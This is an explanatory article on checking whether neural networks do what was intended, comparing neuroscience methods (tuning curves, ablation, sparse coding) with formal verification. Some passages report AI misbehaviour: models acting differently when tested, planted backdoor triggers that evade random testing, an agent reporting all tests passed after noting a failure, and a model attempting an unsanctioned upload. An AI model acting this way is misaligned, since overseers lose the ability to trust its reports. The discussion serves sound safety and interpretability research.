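# Checking that a neural network does what was intended: methods from neuroscience and their limits beside formal verification

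## Networks, brains and the meaning of verification

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the code that multiplies and adds, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers through repeated small corrections on examples. The language models behind chatbots contain billions of these numbers, and no line of code specifies how the model will handle a medical question or a request for a password. Reading the program, as a reviewer might with ordinary software, therefore cannot show whether the network does what its makers intended. One response is to borrow methods from neuroscience, which has spent decades working out what networks of cells do without any design documents.

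### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation on that input. The function f usually has a bend (a common choice replaces every negative sum with zero). Without the bend, any stack of units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Units come in layers, and in the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before. "Activation" also means the whole list of values in a layer. Researchers talk about directions in activation space because they can picture that list as a point in a space with one axis per unit.

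Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, explain training with a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The image goes in as a list of pixel values, and ten numbers come out, one probability for each digit. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers, averaged over the examples. Training starts from random weights. For every weight, the algorithm computes how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

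Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is any weight or bias, L is the loss and η is the step size. The algorithm repeats this update over many small random batches of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. The rule has no terms for strokes or loops. If the trained network contains a unit that responds to loops, the unit is there because it lowered the loss, and somebody has to discover it afterwards.

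Modern language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), the software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of blocks with two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both animals and sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" occurred earlier. An MLP layer then processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so every position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, from which all later layers take their input. A final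 layer converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token. The running sum makes analysis easier because an investigator can split it into the contributions of individual layers.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification was the right one. A specification is an exact statement of what the system is supposed to do and on which inputs. A drug pump that delivers precisely the 5 millilitres an hour in its specification passes verification, but it fails validation if patients of different weights need different doses.

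Both questions are harder to answer for neural networks, because often nobody has written a specification. The closest thing is the loss, which measures how close the network's outputs are to the right answers on the training examples. It doesn't define what the network should do with other inputs, such as a photograph of a cat given to the digit classifier. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of what brain research could offer the field, adopts a scheme that the AI company DeepMind proposed in 2018. The scheme separates specification (getting a system to do what people mean) from assurance (being able to verify that it works as intended). The word "intended" can obscure this distinction, because a check compares a network with what somebody wrote down, and people must judge whether that captures what was intended.

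Looking inside a network can still help with that judgement. Suppose a classifier meets its specification on every test by using a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. An investigator who finds the shortcut learns what the network relies on and that the specification failed to rule it out.

### Three ways to check a network

The most familiar check is testing, which means running the network on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification. Testing takes few resources and works even when the owner keeps the weights secret. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, but the property must be stated exactly, and verification becomes harder as networks grow. Internal analysis draws conclusions from the weights and activations as well as the outputs.

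One reason to examine the inside of a network, even if only its behaviour matters in the end, is that tests cover very few of the possible inputs. An image in the standard digit collection has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images. The usual test set holds 10,000. Most of the rest are meaningless static that the classifier doesn't need to handle well, but there are still far more plausible digits than any test could include. A good score carries over to them only if the network treats similar inputs in similar ways.

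That assumption can fail. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case from 2023, when researchers were giving language models a test from child psychology. In the test, a character finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what the character believes is inside. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 passed. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and the model failed to take the change into account. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many errors of this sort disappeared when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. So perhaps the models represented beliefs well enough but often failed to infer that the character could see into the bag. The models are old now, but the difficulty is general. Each new prompt supported a different account of what the model could do, and the outputs alone did not settle which account was right.

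Mineault and colleagues also point out that ordinary behavioural checks and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) cover only the problems that somebody thought of. They add that identical outputs can have different causes. A false answer may come from missing knowledge, a falsehood copied from the training data, or deception, and each calls for a different remedy.

Capable language models in particular may behave differently when they are being tested. Test prompts often have recognisable features, such as a contrived scenario or a familiar question format. If a model's activations register those features and its behaviour depends on them, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour in use, and more tests of the same kind will not help. Internal analysis might help, because if the model responds to a difference between tests and use, that difference must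 be present somewhere in its activations.

Internal analysis does not replace the other checks. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the field needs "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence.

### Paired methods

Most techniques for analysing a network's internals closely resemble techniques used in neuroscience laboratories. The following table condenses a list of these pairs by Mineault and colleagues.

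| Method | In neuroscience | In artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | A neuron's response as one property of the stimulus varies | A unit's activation as one property of the input varies |
| Preferred stimuli | Mapping by hand, with random noise, or with stimuli that a model has optimised | Inputs optimised to maximise a unit's activation |
| Decoding | Pattern analysis of recorded activity | Probes: simple classifiers that take activations as input |
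| Population analysis | Low-dimensional structure in the joint activity of many neurons | Representations spread over many units |
| Sparse representations | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features out of many |
| Comparing representations | Representational similarity analysis | Centered kernel alignment |
| Causal manipulation | Electrical stimulation; control of neurons by light or heat | Ablation, steering, activation patching |
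| Circuit analysis | Wiring maps; functional study of small circuits | Circuits across layers |
| Dynamics | Attractors and bifurcations | The same tools, mainly for recurrent networks |

Some methods for studying neural networks match their neuroscience counterparts more closely than others. A probe and a brain decoder are the same statistical tool applied to different data. Ablation, which removes or neutralises part of a network, corresponds to a lesion, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, corresponds to stimulation. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Mineault and colleagues count it among the interventions that neuroscientists "could only dream of".

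### What differs between a brain and a network

Most of the differences between brains and artificial networks make the artificial network easier to study. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described them in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of cells, for a limited time, and has limited choice over which ones. Olah can record every unit in a network on millions of images and return the next day to the same units, unchanged. Even a complete wiring diagram of a brain does not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits, while a network's weights file contains both. Mineault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that recordings of almost every neuron in an animal existed only for a small worm and the zebrafish, and that the record for mice was about a million neurons at once.

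A network also gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Cortical neurons respond differently to the same stimulus from one trial to the next, and much of neuroscience's statistical methodology exists to handle that variation. An investigator can also edit a network exactly, setting one unit to zero without directly changing anything else and restoring it afterwards. It is harder to tell what such an edit reveals about the unit's role, because the rest of the network reacts to the change.

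Neural networks have two further advantages over brains as objects of study. First, image networks often use the same weights at every position in the picture, so thousands of units are copies of one another. Olah estimated that the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the comparable early layers of InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one. Second, any laboratory can open InceptionV1 and find the same car-detecting unit in the same place, whereas no two mice have the same neurons.

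In other respects, the brain is easier to study. Neurons with similar tuning often sit side by side in the cortex, and Mineault and colleagues suggest that this arrangement helps interpretation, while artificial networks may pack their representations more densely. The largest mismatch is in dynamics. Brains are recurrent, meaning that activity feeds back and evolves over time, and neuroscientists have strong tools for describing that evolution as a path through a space of states. Older language networks were also recurrent, updating a single hidden state word by word. A transformer processes the whole input in one pass from the first layer to the last and has no natural state of that kind. It does feed each token it generates back in as input, but this loop runs through the text, and tools made for continuous neural dynamics do not carry over directly.

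Full access to a network also has limits. Outsiders can inspect the weights of a commercial model only if its owner allows it, and even someone with every weight has billions of numbers and no explanation of how the model works. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which is a list of machine instructions without the readable source code. The instructions fully specify what the program does, but understanding them takes reverse engineering.

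### From single cells to mechanistic interpretability

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to light at particular places on the retina. Yang and Wang recount how knowledge of the visual system then shaped the layered image networks of the 1980s and 1990s, the forerunners of InceptionV1. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace how neuroscience itself moved from single cells, such as those selective for faces, to codes spread over whole populations, and then to how population activity changes over time.

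Researchers were trying to interpret artificial neural networks before this work was called mechanistic interpretability. The term now covers work that uses a network's units, connections and activations to try to recover the algorithm it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces such attempts back to the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that step between a fixed set of states) from small recurrent networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing was also in use long before the term.

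Hu and colleagues find that research on interpreting neural networks repeated much of the history of neuroscience. From about 2014, researchers catalogued units in image networks that responded to recognisable objects. By 2018, others had shown that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task, and researchers turned to studying features, circuits and populations. Neuroscientists had already learned to be wary of treating a selective cell as an explanation, but network researchers had to learn this for themselves.

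People in neuroscience and AI now describe the two fields as having drifted apart. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview about their "divergent paths" with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also holds a post at Stanford. A neuroscientist's report from that year's Cosyne conference, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), gives a reason. A decade ago, people curious about intelligence and people curious about brains could share a department, but most of the first group has since left for AI research, where there is far more money. Olah asked the conference for help with understanding language models and got a cool reception. The fields have also diverged in the architectures they use. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers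 Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) complains that transformers have had little influence on the study of the brain.

The two fields are not completely separate. A citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found that their literatures are connected and that the connection is growing, which could be true even if people and funding are going separate ways. Mineault and colleagues suspected in 2024 that interpretability researchers might already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights. They saw more left to explore in bringing methods developed on fully visible artificial networks back to the neuroscience laboratory.

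## Stating the claim to be checked

Before anyone can check that a network does what its makers intended, they have to state the intention as a claim about the network that evidence could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies this requirement, familiar from Karl Popper's philosophy of science, to explanations of what happens inside networks. It argues that a refutable claim about the cause of a fault needs a stable part of the network to act on, a predicted effect of doing so, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current explanations lack at least one of these.

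Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) provide a simple example of a well-stated claim in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. The specification is that for every list (t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄), the network's highest-scoring output must be max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄). There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to run the network on every one, and a line of ordinary code can compute the correct answers.

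A language model cannot be tested on every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. For most of the meaningful ones, no program can supply the right answer.

### Behaviour, mechanism and absence

A claim about a network can concern its behaviour (which outputs it gives), its mechanism (how it computes them), or the absence of some property. That property is often a hidden trigger (or backdoor), a pattern in the input that forces a particular output regardless of the rest of the input.

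| Kind of claim | Example for the largest-of-four network | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It names the largest number | One list with a wrong answer |
| Mechanism | It attends most to the largest number and copies it | Forcing its attention onto another number leaves the answer unchanged |
| Absence | No number in first position forces a wrong answer | A number that does |

Running the network on all 16,777,216 lists would settle the claim about behaviour. It would also settle the claim about absence, because any list with a trigger would be among them. It would not settle the claim about mechanism, because a different network might give the same answer on every list by comparing the numbers in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair.

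On larger networks, claims about absence are the hardest to settle by search. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) frames the question as whether some patch (fixed values at fixed places in the input) makes the network assign every input carrying it to class j. To answer no, an investigator must rule out every possible patch. For networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so in the worst case it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe it is harder.

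A claim about triggers also has to include the condition that the forced answer is wrong, which again requires specifying the right answer. In the largest-of-four task, for example, a 63 in first position forces the answer 63 whatever the other numbers are, and that is correct behaviour.

A careless choice of method can make claims about mechanism impossible to refute. Testing such a claim requires a map that translates the network's activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm, such as "largest number so far". In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They demonstrated this on language models with their random starting weights, using the task of finishing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink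 to" with the right name. Untrained models cannot do this task, yet with a flexible enough map they matched the proposed algorithm perfectly when the researchers swapped activations between runs.

If only linear maps are allowed, a claim can again fail the check. But networks may encode some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Anyone making a claim about mechanism should at least state in advance which maps are allowed.

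### Some cases, an average, or every case

Claims also differ in strength. The weakest is that the network was right in the cases somebody tried. A stronger claim is that it is right on average over a distribution, which is a rule for how often each input occurs. Gross and colleagues write such claims in the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here t is an input drawn from the distribution, M(t) is the network's output, l is the correct answer, and f is a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. E is the average, and b is the claimed level. The strongest claim is that the network is right on every input.

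The 151 networks that Gross and colleagues trained on this task had a mean accuracy of 0.9992, with all lists weighted equally. A network with exactly that accuracy satisfies the average claim for b = 0.999 but gets about 13,000 lists wrong.

The average also depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a network failed on every list in which all four numbers are below 7, and on no others. There are 7⁴ = 2,401 such lists, so its accuracy over all lists would be 0.9999. Somebody who used it only to compare numbers below 7 would get a wrong answer every time.

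Random testing can support a claim about the average. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003. If all 10,000 tests pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. In the largest-of-four task, the network could still get about 5,000 lists wrong.

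The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs that an adversary picks. Suppose somebody trained the network to answer 3 whenever the first three numbers are 17, 4 and 9. Only 64 lists fit that pattern, and 10,000 random tests would miss all of them about 96% of the time. Whoever planted the trigger could use it at any time. With a language model, even the distribution of inputs is uncertain, because the prompts change as people find new uses for it.

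### Matching the wording to the evidence

How strong a claim about mechanism can be also depends on the kind of evidence behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that it reveals *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt, had the activations been different, needs even stronger evidence.

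In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 185 published claims with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supported, typically because of words like "encodes" or "the circuit". Under a more lenient coding, the figure was 47%. The study assessed only wording, so the findings behind the claims may well be sound.

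Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at ten papers and found that none included a test that could have falsified its causal claim. Three did check how sensitive their results were to some assumption. One person coded these hand-picked papers, so the audit can't show how common the problem is.

One remedy is to set a numerical pass mark before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that this prevents a researcher from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. For the largest-of-four network, an investigator might predict in writing that forcing attention onto the second-largest number will change the network's answer to that number on at least 95% of lists without ties. A result of 80% would then refute the claim, even if it looked suggestive.

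### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists often sort explanations into three levels, following a scheme from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) summarises the scheme before trying neuroscience's methods on a chip. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps it takes and the representations it works on, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

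For the largest-of-four network, the problem is to return the maximum. One algorithm attends to the largest number and copies it, and another compares the numbers in pairs. The implementation is the particular weights or, at a lower level, the computer's electronics.

A claim about what the makers intended usually belongs at the computational level, since someone who wants the largest number rarely cares how the network finds it. But a bank, for example, may require that a lending model not use an applicant's ethnicity, which restricts the algorithm as well as the answers.

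Internal analysis starts from weights and activations and works upwards. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, observes that most systems neuroscientists are aiming for roughly the algorithmic level, a simplified account of how a circuit transforms information. Somebody who uses their methods to check intent must also show that the algorithm solves the right problem. This would be easy if a network attended only to the largest number in a list and copied it exactly, but if it attends *mostly* to the largest number, somebody has to work out whether that is enough to give the right answer on every list.

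### What counts as understanding a system

Investigators also need a standard for judging whether they have identified the mechanism correctly, because a feeling of insight is not enough. The philosopher Carl Craver, whom Lindsay quotes, warns that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) similarly demand "verification, not persuasion" from interpretability methods.

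Researchers have proposed several standards for judging an analysis. Lindsay's is prediction, meaning that the analysis should suggest new experiments and those experiments should come out as expected. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed repair in a 2002 essay that asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Jonas and Kording add replacement, which means describing a part's inputs, outputs and transformation accurately enough that a synthetic component could replace it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) add compression in *Evaluating Explanations*, where they hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them.

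An account can meet one of these standards and fail another. A table of all 16,777,216 answers predicts every output of the largest-of-four network but compresses nothing. An engineer can repair a network by retraining it on its mistakes without learning how it works, and a second network could replace a layer but be just as hard to understand. A short account can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams whose explanations of the same model both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. For checking intent, the most important standard seems to be prediction on new inputs and under new interventions, because it can show that an account is wrong.

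Researchers disagree about whether trained networks have a short description at all. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that networks trained on complex tasks do. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. Nobody has found similar rules for Go, where any small set leaves out a great deal that matters. They also report that networks that classify everyday photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that the compressed versions were no easier to interpret.

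Their explanation is that most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them. They suggest studying the learning procedure instead, because it fits in a few pages of code.

Lindsay replies that nobody can guarantee a satisfying description, but that it seems reasonable to expect one more compressed than a list of every weight and activation. If extensive analysis failed to find one, that would be worth knowing. Lindsay's expectation is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's doubt, because a description with 100,000 entries could be more compressed than that list and still be too long for anyone to follow.

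A check may not require a description of the whole network. To test how a language model handles passwords, it might be enough to understand the parts that process them. This helps less with claims that a behavior is absent, because a trigger for it could involve any part of the network.

### Why honesty resists specification

The largest-of-four task is unusual because nobody would dispute its specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix software and prove the fixes correct, notes that in general nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention. *claimcheck* (2026) points out that the program checking a proof has access only to the specification, not to the plain-language requirement behind it. Its tool has one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the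 translation with the requirement. This may catch mistakes, but it still relies on a model's judgement about meaning.

Honesty shows how much an exact definition can leave out. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, define an "honesty bug" as a case in which, for some statement p,

F(x) = 1 and S(j_p, p) ≠ S(y, p)

F(x) is 1 if the situation x requires faithful reporting. The term j_p is the model's own judgement about p when it reports, y is its output, and S is 1 for affirming p and 0 for denying it. In their example, an AI agent writes in its reasoning that a software test failed, then reports that all tests passed.

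The definition sensibly excludes bluffing in a game that permits it, and false statements that the model judges to be true. But it also excludes omissions, implied claims and misstated confidence. An agent that mentioned the tests that passed but not the one that failed would have no honesty bug under this definition, though most people would call its report misleading. A system could therefore pass verification against the definition even though the definition itself failed validation.

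The other difficulty is finding out what j_p is. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes the same problem in an older standard for messages between software agents. That standard requires a sender to believe what it asserts, which nobody can verify from outside. Xiao and colleagues would take the judgement from the model's written reasoning where available, but such reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. In one case they cite, the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload something to an outside destination, although its reasoning described responding without using tools. They record the verdict as inconclusive when the evidence is insufficient, and they don't treat a failure to find a conflict as proof of honesty.

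A formal proof is not yet possible, because nobody can write j_p as an exact function of a network's activations. A probe could perhaps read the model's judgement directly, but training it requires examples labelled with that judgement, and the labels that are easy to get record whether a statement is true. A probe trained on them might track truth, or what people commonly say, instead of the model's judgement, and this would show only on statements where the judgement differs from these. The researcher therefore has to decide what honesty means when choosing the labels, much as someone writing a proof has to decide it when stating the theorem.

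It is often more practical to check a narrower claim. For example, "Whenever the log records a failed test, the report does not state that all tests passed" is exact, and a single counterexample in the logs and reports would refute it. However, it covers only one form of dishonesty, and an agent could also violate it by sincerely misreading the log.

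## Recording single units

A claim about mechanism has to refer to some part of the network, and the smallest such part is a single unit. Neuroscientists have long worked at this scale, placing an electrode beside one cell to find out what makes it fire. In an artificial network, it is easy to record a unit but hard to choose the inputs and work out what a response means.

### From stimuli to a label

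An investigator starts with a set of stimuli, which are inputs that differ in some property the unit might respond to. Some researchers borrow stimuli from physiology. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes showing an image network the same 362 shapes that earlier experimenters had used on neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. "Artiphysiology" here means treating a unit the way an electrophysiologist treats a cell.

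The investigator then records the unit's activation for every stimulus and averages the activations for stimuli that share a value of the property. A plot of these averages is the unit's tuning curve. For example, a unit's mean activation might be 0.2 for horizontal lines, 0.9 for lines at 30°, 0.3 at 60° and almost zero at steeper angles. The curve peaks at 30°, and its width shows how quickly the response falls on either side of the peak.

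A tuning curve covers only the property that somebody chose to vary, and this unit might respond even more strongly to a red triangle. The next step is therefore to search for the unit's preferred stimulus. The simplest way is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. Another, called feature visualisation, starts from random pixels and improves them with the same kind of calculation that training uses. The weights stay fixed and the image changes:

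Δx = η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation and η is the step size. This method works less well for text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

The investigator can then label the unit, for example "lines at about 30°", and test the label on new inputs. These should include ordinary inputs as well as extreme ones, and near misses that should not activate the unit. Skipping this test is risky because even transistors in a microprocessor can have neat tuning curves that reveal little about how the chip works.

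### Curve detectors in an image network

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) followed this procedure on ten units in the image classifier InceptionV1, each of which responds to curved edges at a particular orientation. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

Saying that a unit detects curves implies that curves cause its response, rather than something that tends to accompany them. It also implies that the unit still responds when the curve's radius, colour or texture changes, and that it has no second, unrelated function. The researchers also claimed that the ten units together cover all orientations.

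Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term to the search that rewarded variety. This is evidence against a second function, but only near the unit's maximum activation. So they then studied one unit's responses to photographs. It was active in 11% of cases, and many of the images that activated it most strongly were clocks. Someone who saw only those images might have labelled it a clock detector. The researchers traced its activation back to the units that fed it and found that the curves in the images accounted for the response.

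Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. Strong activations went with clear curves. Weak activations were much more common and came from a much more mixed set of images, so whether the label is fair depends on how one counts the images. Clear curves are a tiny share of what the unit responds to if every image counts equally, but curves and imperfect curves make up 55% if images are weighted by the activation they cause. Some of the rest contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

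To plot tuning curves, the researchers measured how each unit's response changed with orientation. The response rose and fell in a bell shape around a preferred angle, and as one unit's response faded, another's began. They also drew artificial curves so that they could set radius and orientation exactly. The best drawings pushed activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. But barely perceptible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the label holds for typical curves but can fail on a nearly identical one.

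A sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), explains from the weights how the network computes these responses. Small edge filters feed units for lines, and lines and simpler curves feed the curve detectors, with positive weights wherever a line lies along the curve. One of the researchers then wrote weights for a curve-detecting network by hand, without looking at the learned ones. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the Alignment Newsletter, says the circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Writing that many was feasible because many of the units are rotated copies of one another, which Shah estimates reduces the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50. On drawn curves, the hand-built units had roughly the same tuning as the learned ones, but they handled colours and textures less well.

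A stricter test is to replace the learned circuit with a hand-built one and run the whole network. The replacement has to produce a number for every input, including weak and messy ones, whereas a label only describes roughly when a unit is active. Later layers calculate with those numbers, so anything the investigator left out can change the network's output. For example, "curve detector" was a reasonable label, but it omitted part of how the learned circuit responds to colours and textures. Comparing tuning curves on plain drawings would not have exposed the omission.

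Replacement also has pitfalls. Andrade (2025) cut sparse circuits out of an image network, one for each category, and tested them on new photographs. The circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, close to the full network's 52.3%. In related work, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, cut-down circuits often scored higher than the original network, with a median peak of 188% of its score. A replacement that does better than the original is not doing the same thing, so the test should compare outputs for each input as well as total accuracy.

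### Selectivity and importance

Researchers who study thousands of units need a number in place of a hand-checked label. A common choice, adapted from neuroscience, is the class selectivity index:

s = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else has an index of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. An index of 0 means the same average for every class, and 1 means that the unit is active for one class only.

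The index can be low even when a unit carries useful information. A unit that averages 0.9 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five divides the classes perfectly in half, but its μ_rest is 0.4 and its index is only 0.38.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks depend more on highly selective units than on others. They fixed units at zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative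 correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

Removing one unit at a time can mislead if several units carry the same information, because the others cover for the missing one. It also cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, got round both problems by changing the training. They added a term to the loss:

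L = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network for every setting.

With α = −1, the ResNet18 network had a mean selectivity of 0.22 instead of 0.35, and its accuracy on a 200-class photograph task rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was close to the original 51.6%. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell 20-fold. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

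Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had merely moved their selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combination with the highest selectivity, and in most layers this maximum fell too. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so some selectivity may have moved into combinations there.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos suggest that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring". This goes slightly further than the experiments, which all involved image classifiers. Selectivity for a whole class such as "cat" is also different from selectivity for a feature such as a curve. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which removing units tuned to edge orientation did more damage than removing others, and another in which removing a class-selective unit hurt particular classes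 but improved others, leaving overall accuracy much the same. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), selectivity matters in the first epochs of training, even if the finished network can do without it.

These results make single-unit recordings weaker evidence of whether a network does what was intended. If the bank that does not want its lending model to use ethnicity found a unit selective for ethnicity, that would not show that the model's decisions depend on it. The model might also use ethnicity even if the bank found no such unit, since a network can evidently tell classes apart with hardly any selective units.

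### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some units respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, a unit in an image network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space that overlaps slightly with the others.

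Two units can represent three features. The units' activations give a point on a plane, and each feature has an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with the arrows 120° apart. A feature's reading is how far the point lies along its arrow. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero gives the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features occur together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come out at half strength. The scheme therefore works well as long as features rarely coincide. It also makes each unit's tuning curve confusing, because each unit responds to more than one feature.

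Adding units makes room for far more features, because a space with many dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a very small network to represent 400 features with 30 units, which required some scheme of this sort.

Visual neuroscientists already had a method for finding such features, called sparse coding. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. Their algorithm found short edges in various positions and orientations, much like the stimuli that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the single unit was not a natural unit for human understanding, and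 used a sparse autoencoder to apply the same principle to the activations of a small language model.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in a list of activations x, converts it to a longer list of feature strengths f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in activation space. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

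L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most feature strengths to zero. The columns of W₂ must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to compensate.

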